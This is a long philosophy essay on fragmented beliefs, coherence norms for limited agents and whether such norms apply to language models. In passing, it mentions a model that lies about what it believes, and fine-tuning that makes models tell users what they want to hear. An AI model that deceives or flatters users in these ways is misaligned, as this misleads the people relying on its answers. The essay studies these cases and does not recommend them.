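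The claim that people *can't* bring the beliefs together is too strong for most human cases. Lewis eventually did, and Sommer and Lombrozo's participants needed only to see their answers on one screen. In these cases "can't" means something like "won't without a reminder", and we don't usually excuse people from a requirement just because nobody has reminded them of it.

Elga and Rayo describe a deeper division, in a patient whose brain has been surgically split, an example they take from Thomas Nagel. Doctors show him a chicken in his left visual field and a shovel in his right. He says that he saw a shovel, but when they ask him to hand over a toy like the thing he saw, he gives them the chicken. A reminder might not help him, and the argument for an exemption from coherence norms is much more convincing for him than for Lewis.

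Even where the separation is deep, the version of the argument that applies the norm only within each compartment faces a problem on one of the two views of fragments that Aronowitz describes. On this view, which she calls dispositionalism, to have fragments is just to behave in a way that several sets of beliefs explain better than one. Each set is then coherent by definition. If someone seemed to have contradictory beliefs in a single fragment, we would divide the fragment in two. A norm of consistency within fragments would therefore be impossible to violate.

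Bendaña and Mandelbaum hold the other view, that fragments are real parts of the mind, and so we can ask whether the contents of one are consistent. A person could then break a norm that applies within fragments, if only until they noticed. Restricting the norm to fragments therefore depends on people having separate stores, and the evidence for that is the weaker part of the psychological case.

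Elga and Rayo's requirement of logical competence is dispositionalist, and an agent can still violate it. But it only covers sentences that a person has in mind together, so it doesn't forbid Lewis to have one map for the street and another for the train.

### Losses between compartments

The two usual complaints about incoherent credences also apply when the incoherence is between compartments. Suppose Nadia's credence in rain tomorrow is 0.6 at home and 0.4 at work, where she remembers a colleague's forecast of drought. In each place her credences are coherent. At home she pays 60 cents for a ticket that returns $1 if it rains. At work she pays 60 cents for a ticket that returns $1 if it doesn't. She has spent $1.20 and will get back $1 whether or not it rains, as she would with incoherent credences in a unified mind.

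The same goes for accuracy. Let her credence in rain be $a$ in one compartment and $b$ in the other, and add up the Brier scores for both. If we replace $a$ and $b$ with their average, the total penalty falls by

$$(a-b)^2$$

whether or not it rains. With credences of 0.6 and 0.4 her total is 1.04 in either case. If she had a credence of 0.5 in both places, it would be 1.00. Her divided state is dominated, although neither half of it is.

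But these results don't prove that Nadia is irrational. A married couple with a joint bank account might have different credences in rain, one 0.6 and the other 0.4. A bookmaker who sold each of them a ticket could take 20 cents from the account, and their combined inaccuracy would fall if they both moved to 0.5. Neither spouse has made a mistake in reasoning, so if Nadia has, it must be because her two compartments belong to one person.

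This comparison helps explain a dilemma that Bendaña (2024), in *Fragmentation and Some Applications*, raises for anyone who believes in norms of rationality. He argues that such norms can't be both *impersonal* and *interfragmentary*. Interfragmentary norms hold between fragments. It is natural to understand an impersonal norm as one that doesn't depend on which attitudes belong to the same person. Such a norm has to treat Nadia at home and Nadia at work like the husband and wife.

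If coherence norms don't apply between fragments, then, as Bendaña points out, no agent's fragmented beliefs could be irrational, however badly the fragments conflicted and however idealised the agent was. That is hard to accept, because someone with unlimited memory and speed who kept two contradictory maps of Princeton for no reason would surely have something wrong with her.

If we keep norms between fragments, we have to say why it matters that both fragments belong to one person. A reasonable answer is that one person needs a single opinion to plan with. When the husband learns that his wife disagrees with him, he may listen to her reasons and keep his own opinion, and they can go on disagreeing for years. Nadia can't leave her two credences in disagreement once she learns that they differ, because she makes plans that cover both home and work and needs one estimate of how likely rain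 is. Lewis, too, was a single traveller who had to get from the street to the railway. Elga and Rayo's account also attributes beliefs to the whole person rather than to a row of the table.

So the norm does presuppose some unity, but much less than Lai thought. It requires that there be one agent, but not that everything the agent believes always be available. Lewis was nowhere near divided enough to put that in doubt, but Egan notes that with enough division it might become unclear whether there is a single agent or two who take turns controlling one body. If there were two, the norm would not hold between them, for the same reason that it doesn't hold between husband and wife.

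### A duty to become more unified

A defender of the exemption might say that rationality permits being divided now but requires some effort to become less divided over time. Elga and Rayo do think that rational people must often follow trains of thought that make their minds more unified. In their model, attending to a sentence makes some logical information obvious, and the agent then adds that information to every row of the table. Attending to a sentence is itself an option, so the choice rule determines when it is worth doing.

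In one of their examples, Moriarty's associate offers Watson a bet that costs £5 and pays £100 if a complicated sentence is true. The sentence is a contradiction, but Watson can't see that at a glance. Suppose his credence in it is 0.2. If he accepts at once, he expects to gain

$$0.2 \times 95 - 0.8 \times 5 = 15$$

pounds. If he works out first whether the sentence is true and bets only if it is, he expects $0.2 \times 95 = 19$. Thinking is worth £4 to him, so he should do it unless the effort would cost him more than that. As he goes through the parts of the sentence, each bit of information spreads through his table, until he sees that the sentence can't be true and turns down the bet.

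This gives Watson a duty to think because he is unsure and knows it. But Egan's friend, on the way upstairs, was nearly certain that the computer would work. If the friend's credence was 0.99 and a wasted trip was as bad as losing £1, stopping to think would have seemed worth about a penny. So the choice rule gives people little reason to look for the conflicts that their compartments hide well, which are the ones this duty was supposed to deal with. Something was still wrong with the friend's beliefs, so here too an evaluation can apply when no directive does.

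It is also hard to see why people should have a duty to remove their divisions if the divisions were not a defect. If the duty were purely practical, like Watson's interest in keeping his £5, it would disappear whenever nothing was at stake. But Lewis's beliefs about Princeton would have been just as contradictory if he had never gone there again.

Noticing a conflict doesn't always end it. Aronowitz cites Augustine, who says in the *Confessions* that he came to think God is immaterial but couldn't stop imagining God as spread out in space. He tried to drive the images away, but they came straight back. Aronowitz suggests that such cases pose a problem for views like Yalcin's, on which people reason from only one fragment at a time, since Augustine seems to have been at least partly aware of both the belief and the images that conflicted with it. For someone in his position, a demand to unify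 his mind at once would be as hard to meet as a demand to believe every logical truth.

### When it is better to stay divided

Egan (2008), in *Seeing and believing*, argues that even a mind with more memory could have good reason to keep some beliefs in compartments. Perception and other processes can produce beliefs automatically, and some of these processes are unreliable. If a person can't stop an unreliable process from producing beliefs, it may be better to keep those beliefs in a compartment, where they can't affect all her reasoning and action.

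We can test this with accuracy scores. Suppose the chance of rain is 90%, and Nadia has seen a good forecast that says so. But she also reads a horoscope that promises sunshine, and whenever she thinks of it, she can't help having a credence of only 0.1 in rain. If her mind is divided, she has that credence when she chats about horoscopes and a credence of 0.9 when she decides whether to take an umbrella. If her mind were unified, the horoscope would win everywhere. The table gives the expected Brier scores, added over the two situations:

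| Credence in rain when chatting | Credence in rain when packing | Expected total score | Can she reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.36 | No |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | No |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.92 | Yes |

Of the two states she can reach, Nadia should prefer the divided one. She will also take her umbrella. This is the problem of the second best again. A unified credence of 0.5 would be better than her divided state whatever the weather, but she can't reach it, and the unified state she would actually end up in is much worse than the divided one.

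Egan also considers a student who becomes convinced in a philosophy seminar that nothing causes anything. She can't play billiards on that assumption. Perhaps she does best to argue from it in the seminar and forget about it at the table. This example is less persuasive than the horoscope, because she could also treat her success at billiards as evidence against the argument. If she never compares the belief she argues from with the one she plays by, she will never find out which she ought to give up.

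Limited capacity gives people a further reason not to have everything in mind at once. Someone driving around Baltimore doesn't need what she knows about the streets of New Brunswick, so it helps if her beliefs about Baltimore are the only ones that come to mind. But her beliefs about the two cities don't have to conflict, whereas Nadia's horoscope does conflict with the forecast. By keeping the two apart, Nadia limits the damage from a belief she would be better off without.

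## What standards of coherence can limited agents meet?

Nadia avoids getting wet by keeping the horoscope apart from the forecast, but that doesn't settle how coherent the rest of her beliefs should be. She can't make them fully coherent, so a standard for limited agents has to be one they can meet. It must still rule out some combinations of beliefs, because if an agent could rationally hold any combination, we couldn't use some of its beliefs to predict its other beliefs or its actions.

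### Some inferences and some inconsistencies

In his 1986 book *Minimal Rationality*, Cherniak set a very low standard for rationality. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his consistency condition requires only that an agent sometimes eliminate some of the inconsistencies that arise among its beliefs. He also expected minimally rational agents to make straightforward inferences when they need to. Lewis meets this standard, because although he held contradictory beliefs about Princeton for a while, he changed his mind once he brought them together. Cherniak thought it would be irrational to aim much higher, because people usually have more worthwhile things to do than look for inconsistencies.

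Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson doubted that we can make sense of inconsistent believers. Suppose Albert believes $p$, which entails $q$, but also believes that $q$ is false. No possible world fits both beliefs, so it is hard to say what he takes the world to be like. Cherniak replied that people can fall short of ideal rationality without becoming unintelligible. For example, each of Lewis's walks around Princeton made sense given some of his beliefs.

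A more serious complaint is that the condition is too weak. Someone who removed only a few inconsistencies, and only at arbitrary times, would satisfy it. Cherniak answered with a theory of feasible inferences, which ranks kinds of inference by how difficult they are for a particular kind of thinker. The easier an inference is, the more we can expect the thinker to make it. But he argued in *Feasible Inferences* that we can't work out most of this ranking from the idea of an agent alone. Any agent must be able to make some inferences, and we need psychology to find out which ones.

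Psychology may not settle which standards limited agents can meet either. Hoek discusses a puzzle in which Jack, who is unmarried, is looking at Kate, and Kate is looking at George, who is married. Is an unmarried person looking at a married person? In a survey by Toplak and Stanovich, 86% of people answered that there wasn't enough information to tell. The answer is yes. If Kate is married, unmarried Jack is looking at her, and if she isn't, she is looking at married George.

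Most people can follow this inference as soon as someone mentions the two possibilities. It is easy if we rank inferences by the difficulty of their steps, but hard if we rank them by how often people manage them unaided. Cherniak's condition doesn't specify which ranking to use when deciding whether the 86% fell short.

### Beliefs as answers to questions

Hoek explains this as a failure to ask whether Kate is married. Like Yalcin, he thinks every belief answers a question, and he bases a standard of rationality on this idea.

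A question divides the possibilities into groups, one for each complete answer. "What date is it?" divides them more finely than "What month is it?", and anyone who has settled the date has settled the month. Hoek therefore calls the question about the month *part* of the question about the date. A belief consists of a question $Q$ and an answer $A$ to it, and its direct consequences are the answers it gives to parts of $Q$. In symbols, the belief $B^R$ is a direct consequence of $A^Q$ when

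$$R \text{ is part of } Q \quad \text{and} \quad A \models B.$$

A minimally rational person believes all the direct consequences of her beliefs. If she believes that Fred's phone number is 49753, for example, she also believes that it starts with a four. And if she has a view on a question, that view includes whatever she believes about the question's parts.

A part of a part is itself a part, so every conclusion in a chain of direct consequences is also a direct consequence of the starting point. This avoids the problem that Elga and Rayo found with chains of obvious steps.

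### Thirteen cartons and 156 eggs

Closure needs this protection even when there is only one step. Let $p$ be the claim that a box holds thirteen cartons of a dozen eggs and nothing else, and let $q$ be the claim that it holds 156 eggs. Joe believes $p$ but hasn't done the multiplication. Suppose that anyone who believes a conjunction believes each half of it, and that anyone who believes a proposition believes every proposition that is true in exactly the same possibilities.

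Since $p$ entails $q$, "$p$ and $q$" is true in exactly the same possibilities as $p$. Joe believes $p$, so by the assumption about equivalent propositions he believes "$p$ and $q$", and by the assumption about conjunctions he believes $q$:

$$p \in B \;\Rightarrow\; (p \text{ and } q) \in B \;\Rightarrow\; q \in B.$$

The argument works for any $p$ that entails any $q$. So two mild assumptions commit Joe to every consequence of each thing he believes.

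Hoek keeps the assumption about conjunctions and rejects the one about equivalent propositions. Suppose Joe's belief answers the question "Does the box hold just thirteen cartons of a dozen?" That question divides the possibilities into those where it does and those where it doesn't. "Does it hold 156 eggs?" divides them differently, because 26 cartons of six would also make 156, so on Hoek's theory it is not part of Joe's question. To believe "$p$ and $q$", Joe would have to make both divisions, and he has made only the first. He can therefore hold his belief without believing "$p$ and $q$", even though the two are true in the same possibilities.

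But suppose Joe has a view on a bigger question, "What does the box hold, carton by carton?" Every complete answer fixes the total number of eggs, so the question of the total is part of the bigger one, and the theory implies that Joe already believes there are 156. Hoek could reply that forming a view on a big question takes effort, and that the multiplication is part of that effort. But Joe can easily picture thirteen cartons of twelve eggs and still have to multiply, so the theory explains failures to ask a question better than it explains failures to calculate.

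Hoek's account also distinguishes glaring inconsistencies from hidden ones. Someone who believes that Jill and Jack are over 21 can't rationally believe that Jane and Jill are under 18, because the two beliefs give conflicting answers to the question of Jill's age. But a person might believe that Hob is taller than Nob, Nob is taller than Cob, and Cob is taller than Hob. No two of these beliefs disagree about anyone's height, so Hoek counts the inconsistency as hidden and allows it.

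Lewis's three beliefs about Princeton pass the same test, as long as he had no view on the combined question of which way the street and the railway run. Passing means only that he was minimally rational, since his beliefs still couldn't all have been true.

Some ordinary people may fall below even this standard. Lucille couldn't name the youngest von Trapp child but said yes to "Is it Gretl?" That question is part of "What is the name?", and she presumably had some view on the larger question, even if only that the name wasn't Napoleon. If she already believed it was Gretl, then on Hoek's theory she should have been able to name the child. Hoek would have to say either that she was less than minimally rational or that she didn't believe it until somebody asked.

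### Measuring the distance from coherence

Agents can also meet a standard to different degrees. The philosopher Lyle Zynda compares coherence to the specification for a cylinder. No lathe can turn a perfect cylinder, but a machinist can still use the specification to judge which parts came out better. To judge credences this way, we need a measure of how far they are from coherent.

Staffel (2015), in *Measuring the overall incoherence of credence functions*, compares several. One family of measures uses the loss that a Dutch book guarantees, divided by the amount at stake, since otherwise a bookmaker could double anyone's incoherence by doubling the bets. Nadia loses 20 cents on two $1 tickets, which gives 0.10. Another family measures the distance to the nearest coherent credences. With squared distance, which goes with the Brier score, this is

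$$I(cr) = \min_{c \text{ coherent}} \; \sum_p \big(cr(p) - c(p)\big)^2.$$

Nadia's credences of 0.6 and 0.6 have an incoherence of 0.02 on this measure, which is also how much her Brier score would improve if she moved to 0.5 and 0.5. An agent's incoherence on this measure always equals the largest gain in accuracy that she could be certain of.

De Bona and Staffel (2017) show in *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters* that, for suitable measures, certain ways of becoming less incoherent always make an agent more accurate. One way is to move straight towards the nearest coherent credences. Nadia did this when she lowered both of her credences to 0.55, so she became more accurate even though she was still incoherent.

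### Whether less incoherence is always better

De Bona and Staffel say that being less incoherent and being more accurate are compatible aims but not equivalent ones. A case in Konek's *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value* shows how much these aims can differ. Joshua knows that a coin has a 20% chance of landing heads. His credence in heads is 0.2, as it should be, but his credence in tails is also 0.2. The last column of the table gives his expected Brier score, calculated from the known chance. The row with credences of 0.2 and 0.7 is an addition to Konek's example.

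| Credence in heads | Credence in tails | Incoherence | Score if heads | Score if tails | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.005 | 1.13 | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.28 | 0.08 | 0.32 |

The nearest coherent credences, 0.5 and 0.5, are certain to be more accurate than Joshua's, but they ignore what he knows about the coin. He would do much better to keep his credence in heads and raise his credence in tails. Even if he raised it only to 0.7 and remained incoherent, he could expect a better accuracy score than with 0.5 and 0.5. Unlike the mother in Daoust's example, who couldn't change one of her credences, Joshua can choose both of his, yet moving to the nearest coherent pair is still the wrong change for him to make.

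Making himself immune to Dutch books can also cost Joshua money. Konek imagines a choice between two gambles. The cautious one pays 3 if the coin lands heads and 4 if it lands tails, and the risky one loses 1 on heads and pays 6 on tails. Given the true chances, the cautious gamble is worth 3.8 on average and the risky one 4.6. If Joshua relies on his credence of 0.2 in heads, he picks the risky gamble, which is the better option. If he moves that credence to 0.5 to become immune to Dutch books, the risky gamble looks worth only 2.5 to him and the cautious one 3.5, so he switches to the worse option. Konek proposes measuring how useful credences are by how well they guide choices rather than by Dutch books.

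Babic argues in *Approximate Coherentism and Luck* that ranking people by how incoherent they are depends too much on luck to be a judgment of their rationality. In his example, two people have incoherent credences about the bias of a coin, and one is less incoherent than the other. They toss the coin once and update on the result in the same diligent way. Babic shows that their ranking stays the same if the coin lands one way but can reverse if it lands the other way, even though neither person has reasoned any better or worse than before.

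Babic's argument needs an account of how an incoherent person should update. De Bona and Staffel note in *Updating Incoherent Credences* (2021) that the usual rule, conditionalization, isn't defined for incoherent credences, and they look for a property that good updating plans should have whether or not the agent starts out coherent. Babic multiplies the credence in each hypothesis by how well that hypothesis predicted the toss. He doesn't rescale the results, because rescaling would remove the incoherence he wants to track. His example won't trouble someone who thinks new evidence is a good occasion for rescaling. The example does count against using a measure of incoherence to grade someone's reasoning, but not against using it to describe her current credences.

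Thorstad argues in *Accuracy and Coherence* that, past a certain point, changes to how we think that make our judgments more accurate will often make them less coherent. If he is right, a limited agent who cares about accuracy may have reason to accept some incoherence that she could avoid.

It is also hard in practice to measure how incoherent Nadia's two mathematical credences are. Somebody has to know that the statements can't both be true, and the proof of that was too long for anyone to check. Someone who did know could calculate that her incoherence was 0.02, but Nadia can't use that number because she doesn't know which way to adjust her credences.

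### A market in mathematical claims

Nadia needs a way to form sensible credences before she has the proof, and ordinary probability theory doesn't supply one. For example, if the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, then the claim that it is follows from "1 + 1 = 2", as it does from any other claim, so a coherent agent must be at least as confident of it as of "1 + 1 = 2".

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) replaces coherence with a condition on a market. Each sentence $\phi$ in a formal language has a share worth $1 if $\phi$ is true and nothing if it is false. On day $n$, a reasoner posts a price $\mathbb{P}_n(\phi)$ for each share and has to buy and sell at that price. These prices are the reasoner's credences. A process of deduction reveals a few more theorems each day.

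Traders place orders based on the prices. A trader is *efficiently computable* if the time it needs to work out its strategy for day $n$ grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$. Each day, we value a trader's holdings in every possibility that the theorems published so far haven't ruled out. A trader *exploits* the market if the set of all these valuations, over all days, has a lower bound but no upper bound, so its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no efficiently computable trader exploits its prices.

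Suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem is proved on day 10, the trader has risked about $5 by then. From that day on, it makes 50 cents on every share it buys, so its profit grows without limit and the reasoner's prices fail the test.

A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose "$\phi$ or $\psi$" is a theorem but neither $\phi$ nor $\psi$ is. A trader who buys ten shares of $\phi$ at 20 cents and ten of $\psi$ at 30 cents spends $5 on shares worth at least $10 in every remaining possibility.

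The market condition is a weaker version of the requirement to avoid Dutch books. Under the original requirement, a bookmaker who knows one logical fact that you don't can take your money, so only the logically omniscient are safe. The market condition limits the bookmaker's computing power and allows any finite loss. Nadia's loss of 20 cents violates the original requirement, but she violates the market condition only if some efficient trader can keep taking money from her without limit.

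Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can meet the condition. They require traders to respond to prices without sudden jumps, so a trader that buys a share at a low price and sells it at a high one must do neither at some price in between. Each day, the program adds more traders to a combination and sets prices at which the combination has nothing to gain.

### What the market guarantees, and when

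A logical inductor treats its credences as market prices. Each price converges, because otherwise a trader could keep buying low and selling high. In the limit, the credences are probabilistically coherent, with 1 for every theorem and 0 for every sentence that the axioms refute.

A reasoner can easily end up with a credence of 1 in all the theorems and in nothing else, as Garrabrant and colleagues point out, by giving every sentence a credence of 0 and changing it to 1 when a proof appears. A logical inductor does better, because it learns patterns before the proofs appear. Suppose a program takes longer and longer to run and always outputs 0, 1 or 2, though nobody can prove this in general. For each day $n$ there is a sentence saying that the program will output 0, 1 or 2 on input $n$. If the inductor kept pricing these sentences well below \$1, a trader could buy one, wait for the program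 to finish, collect the dollar and start again. So the inductor's credence in the $n$th sentence on day $n$ approaches 1, even if the computation that confirms the sentence will take centuries. If remote digits of π are hard to predict, it learns to give each possible digit a credence of about 10%.

None of these results gives a useful bound on when it will hold. A trader can make only a finite profit in a finite number of days, so a logical inductor remains one if we change its prices on any finite number of days. We could set every price to $1 for the first million days, even the prices of contradictions, and the condition would still hold. We therefore can't use the condition to show that any of a reasoner's credences today is wrong.

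The program itself is also very slow. Garrabrant and colleagues call their solution "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They add that it doesn't decide what to think about, which a limited agent has to do all the time.

### Judging choices instead of prices

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), by Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer, starts from decisions. Its agent faces one decision after another, and each time it picks an option and estimates the reward. It doesn't need a credence in every sentence. It has access to *hypotheses*, which are rules that recommend an option and promise a certain reward.

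In the long run, the agent must not overestimate its rewards on average. If an efficiently computable hypothesis keeps predicting a higher reward than the agent expects, the agent must keep testing it from time to time, and may reject it only if the rewards fall short of its predictions. Suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between a sure 15 cents and a ticket that pays $1 if some remote digit of π is a 7. A hypothesis that recommends the ticket and values it at 50 cents will fail when the agent tests it, while one that recommends the 15 cents will always predict the reward correctly. The agent learns to value the tickets at about 10 cents and mostly takes the cash.

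Unlike the logical inductor's standard, this one applies directly to what agents do, but it too concerns only the long run. An agent can make any finite number of bad choices and still satisfy it, even though a single bad choice can be fatal.

### Axioms without the theorem

Ruth is a student who believes the axioms of arithmetic. She hasn't yet derived the theorem that there are infinitely many primes, and her credence in it is 0.6. She fails the standard of full coherence but does better by most of the weaker standards.

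By Cherniak's standard, an agent is minimally rational as long as she makes some of the inferences that are feasible for her. It is hard to say whether the inference in Euclid's proof is feasible. The proof takes only a few lines and most students can follow it, but few would think of it themselves.

Hoek suggests that Ruth can believe the axioms without believing the theorem because none of the axioms is about primes or how many there are. He says we can see this only "faintly", and he is right to be cautious. Taken literally, his definitions imply that Ruth already believes the theorem. He treats questions as ways of dividing up possibilities. Arithmetic is the same in every possibility, so "How many primes are there?" doesn't divide them, and on his definitions a question that doesn't divide them is part of every question. To avoid this result, Hoek would need possibilities in which arithmetic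 is different.

The market condition allows her credence of 0.6, and would also allow 0.01. She would violate it if her credence never approached 1 after the proof came out, or if someone kept showing her theorems from an easily generated series and she never learned to trust them. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer would judge her by her bets. She can turn down a good bet on the primes today, but she can't forever ignore a simple rule that would have made her money.

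Ruth is now at fault only on the graded measure. Suppose her credence is 1 in the axioms, taken together, and 0.6 in the theorem. Coherence requires her to be at least as confident of the theorem as of the axioms. The nearest credences that meet this requirement are 0.8 in each, so her incoherence is $0.2^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.08$. But the smallest change that would remove it includes starting to doubt the axioms. She would do better to keep her confidence in them and look up Euclid's proof.

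## Do coherence norms apply to language models at all?

Ruth's doubts about the primes make her less than fully coherent. A textbook that prints the axioms of arithmetic but omits the theorem violates no coherence norm, because it has no beliefs. We can call a language model irrational for giving contradictory answers only if it is more like Ruth than like the textbook in this respect.

Hofweber and colleagues think that whether coherence norms apply to a language model depends on how its developers trained it. They don't think it is enough that we can learn facts from the model. We can learn from tracks in the snow which animals passed, but the snow doesn't know anything about animals. Hofweber and colleagues are willing to assume that a model's internal states represent the world, because they think belief takes more than representation.

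### Truth as the standard of belief

According to Hofweber and colleagues, belief differs from states like imagining because a state is a belief only if truth is its standard of correctness, so any false belief is defective. Someone who wrongly believes she is head chef at a French restaurant has made a mistake, even if the belief makes her a more confident cook, but she could imagine being head chef without making one.

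They argue that no state of a purely pre-trained model meets this condition. The model's task is to predict how text continues, and its internal states are good or bad depending on how much they help. If a simple but false picture of Princeton improves the model's predictions of text about the town, nothing is wrong with the picture, given its purpose. So the model has no beliefs and is arational, like the toaster. It would also be odd to demand consistency from it, since much of the text it has to predict is contradictory, whereas people learn from the world, which contains no contradictions.

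Developers can give a model's states the missing aim at truth by rewarding truthful answers in fine-tuning, or by connecting the model to a camera so that its states respond to what is in front of the camera. They can also train the model on text chosen because it is true. Text that merely happens to be true isn't enough, because truth would then not be part of the states' purpose. Once the states aim at truth, inconsistent ones can't all meet that standard, so Hofweber and colleagues conclude that the consistency norm applies. They think the norm of probabilistic coherence applies too, because of Joyce's argument that incoherent credences are needlessly inaccurate.

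The aim of truth does not directly support a norm of consistency for large sets of beliefs. A model that has answered thousands of questions truthfully should probably also say that some of its answers are wrong, for the same reason that an author apologises in her preface for mistakes. The aim of truth does support a norm against contradictions among a few beliefs, and this norm covers Lewis's three claims about Princeton.

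### What raters reward

It is less clear whether fine-tuning gives models truth as an aim, because the people who rate a model's answers can reward only what seems true to them. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein 2024) describes this kind of training as making models better at telling users what they want to hear. Hofweber and colleagues mention the problem but leave it for later work.

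The problem matters for coherence in particular because raters can be inconsistent. Suppose Lewis, before he noticed his mistake, rates a model's answers about Princeton. He approves of "Nassau Street runs east-west" when he is on the street, "the railway runs north-south" when he is on the train, and "they are parallel" when he is at home. If the states behind these answers are only supposed to produce answers that raters like, all three states are doing what they are supposed to do, even though the answers are jointly inconsistent.

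What language models are supposed to do depends on where their states get their functions. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, explain why philosophers need the idea of a function. Suppose that flies cause a certain state in a frog's brain, and that bees occasionally do too. Unless the state is *supposed* to respond to flies, we can't say that the frog has mistaken a bee for a fly, only that the state responds to both. A function may come from a history of selection or, in some artificial systems, from what the designers intended.

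If designers' intentions count, and the designers asked raters to reward truth, then the model's states are still supposed to be accurate even if the raters were inconsistent, just as a thermostat set with a faulty thermometer is still supposed to track the temperature. The case is harder if only selection counts, since training kept the states because they won approval. But raters often approve of an answer because it is true, and Millière and Buckner cite an argument by Mollo and Millière that fine-tuning can therefore select states for their contribution to factual accuracy. This argument is more convincing for questions whose answers raters can look up than for questions on which they share a prejudice. Developers can also have a program check answers to arithmetic problems, so that nobody's opinion affects the reward, but this doesn't help with street directions.

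Pre-training may supply more of an aim than Hofweber and colleagues allow. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein 2026) compares training to natural selection, since both preserve whatever improves performance. Tracking the world helps a model predict text about it, so training may select some of the model's states because they track the world. Herrmann and Levinstein add that we can't infer how a system works from what it was trained to do. Evolution favoured people who reproduced, yet people track the truth at least some of the time.

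Hofweber and colleagues anticipate part of this and reply that if tracking the truth is only a means to predicting text, truth isn't the standard. But the same reasoning would cast doubt on truth as the standard for human beliefs, if our capacity for them evolved only because it helped our ancestors reproduce. They count the cook's useful false belief as defective, so they need to explain why a useful false state in a pre-trained model is not. One difference is that the model must also predict what mistaken people write. To continue a flat-earth pamphlet well, it needs to use what the writer thinks about the earth, not what is true. That gives truth a smaller role in pre-training, but doesn't show that it has none.

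### A credence from the word "yes"

Even if a model has beliefs, its credences are hard to measure. Economists sometimes pay people according to the accuracy of their forecasts, to give them a reason to report their real credences. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that this won't work on a model that can't receive the money and may not care about it.

Hofweber and colleagues start instead from the probability that a model assigns to "yes" as the reply to "Is it the case that $p$?" The model might also agree by replying "yeah" or "indeed", so they add up the probabilities of all such replies to get $as(p)$, the probability of assent. They do the same for "no" and its equivalents to get $ds(p)$, the probability of dissent. Replies that avoid the question drop out, and the credence is

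$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}.$$

Suppose we ask whether Nassau Street runs east-west. The model gives "yes" a probability of 0.50, other ways of agreeing 0.04, and all ways of disagreeing 0.06. The remaining 0.40 goes to replies such as "you should consult a map". Its credence is then

$$\frac{0.54}{0.54 + 0.06} = 0.90.$$

Hofweber and colleagues don't count statements of confidence, such as "I am quite sure that it does", as assent. They want to ask whether a model's expressed confidence matches its credence, and they couldn't if its expressed confidence helped determine its credence.

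The definition allows credences to be incoherent, as it should if coherence is a norm that a model can break. Suppose we also ask whether the street does *not* run east-west, and the model gives 0.12 to agreeing and 0.36 to disagreeing. Its credence in the negation is then 0.25, and the two credences add up to 1.15 instead of 1. But some of the excess may arise because "yes" is an ambiguous answer to a negative question in English.

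The formula also ignores replies that neither agree nor disagree, which get almost all the probability when a model writes out its reasoning first. If 0.009 goes to agreeing and 0.001 to disagreeing, the credence is again 0.90, although it is based on only 1% of the probability. We could measure the credence after the model finishes reasoning, but it might have changed by then.

Hofweber and colleagues say their formula captures only *revealed* belief and fails for a model that can lie. If a model believed the street runs northeast-southwest but always told people it runs east-west, the lie would count as a firm belief under the formula.

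A more basic objection, which Millière and Buckner attribute to Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street, is that nobody has shown how to derive credences in propositions from probabilities of words. A probability of 0.7 for "yes" could be a forecast that seven writers in ten would say yes, which is not itself a credence of 0.7, just as a belief about chances is not.

### Coherence as a condition of having beliefs

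So far we have asked first whether a model has beliefs and then whether those beliefs ought to cohere. Some philosophers think we can't separate the two questions.

According to *interpretationism*, a system has beliefs and desires if they best explain what it does. The system's training matters only through its effects on behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein describe models that write software by making a plan, running tests and changing the code when a test fails. A natural explanation is that the model wants to satisfy the user and believes that a certain line contains the error.

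The linguist Kyle Mahowald and the philosopher Harvey Lederman reach a similar view from a puzzle about names. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), they first defend the idea that models, like libraries, only pass on meaning from texts that people wrote. But a model can draw a picture out of keyboard characters and make up names for the picture's parts, and no earlier text fixes what those names refer to. They suggest crediting the model with an intention to name the parts if that best explains what it writes.

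Such explanations require coherent behaviour. Donald Davidson held that a subject has beliefs only if they are largely coherent. On his view, gross incoherence in a model would show that it had no beliefs, and therefore that it wasn't irrational. Lesser inconsistencies could still be irrational, just as a chess player who makes one illegal move breaks the rules, while someone who puts the pieces anywhere isn't playing chess.

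Whether the norm applies to a model therefore depends partly on how close the model comes to meeting it. A model that gives three conflicting answers about Princeton but otherwise handles questions about the town sensibly may be in Lewis's position. If a model's answers on every subject changed with the wording of the question, it would have no beliefs, and the norm would no more apply to it than to the drawer of maps.

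Davidson's condition doesn't specify how much coherence is enough. Herrmann and Levinstein avoid setting a threshold by treating coherence as a matter of degree. It is one of four conditions they give for an internal state to count as a belief. The other three are that the state is usually accurate where we would expect the model to know the answer, that it works the same way across subjects, and that the model uses it to produce its output. They look inside the model because they doubt that its behaviour alone will reveal stable beliefs.

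Researchers often look for a model's beliefs with a *probe*, a small separate program trained to tell true sentences from false ones using only the model's internal activity. One kind of probe was over 80% accurate on common facts. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, about what guessing would achieve. The probe was apparently detecting something other than truth. Because this is a fault in the measurement, the model might still have had coherent beliefs that the probe missed. Coherent results would not have been enough to show that the probe had found beliefs either, since the sentences that are true in a well-constructed novel are also coherent.

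Later evidence is more favourable. *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard, 2026) applied the four conditions to several models. In large models, the probes separated truths from falsehoods well, and changing the activity the probes picked out reliably changed what the models did, but coherence was only moderate. On Herrmann and Levinstein's account, these results make it fairly useful to speak of beliefs. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) instead tests whether a single number can stand for a model's belief and predict many of its answers.

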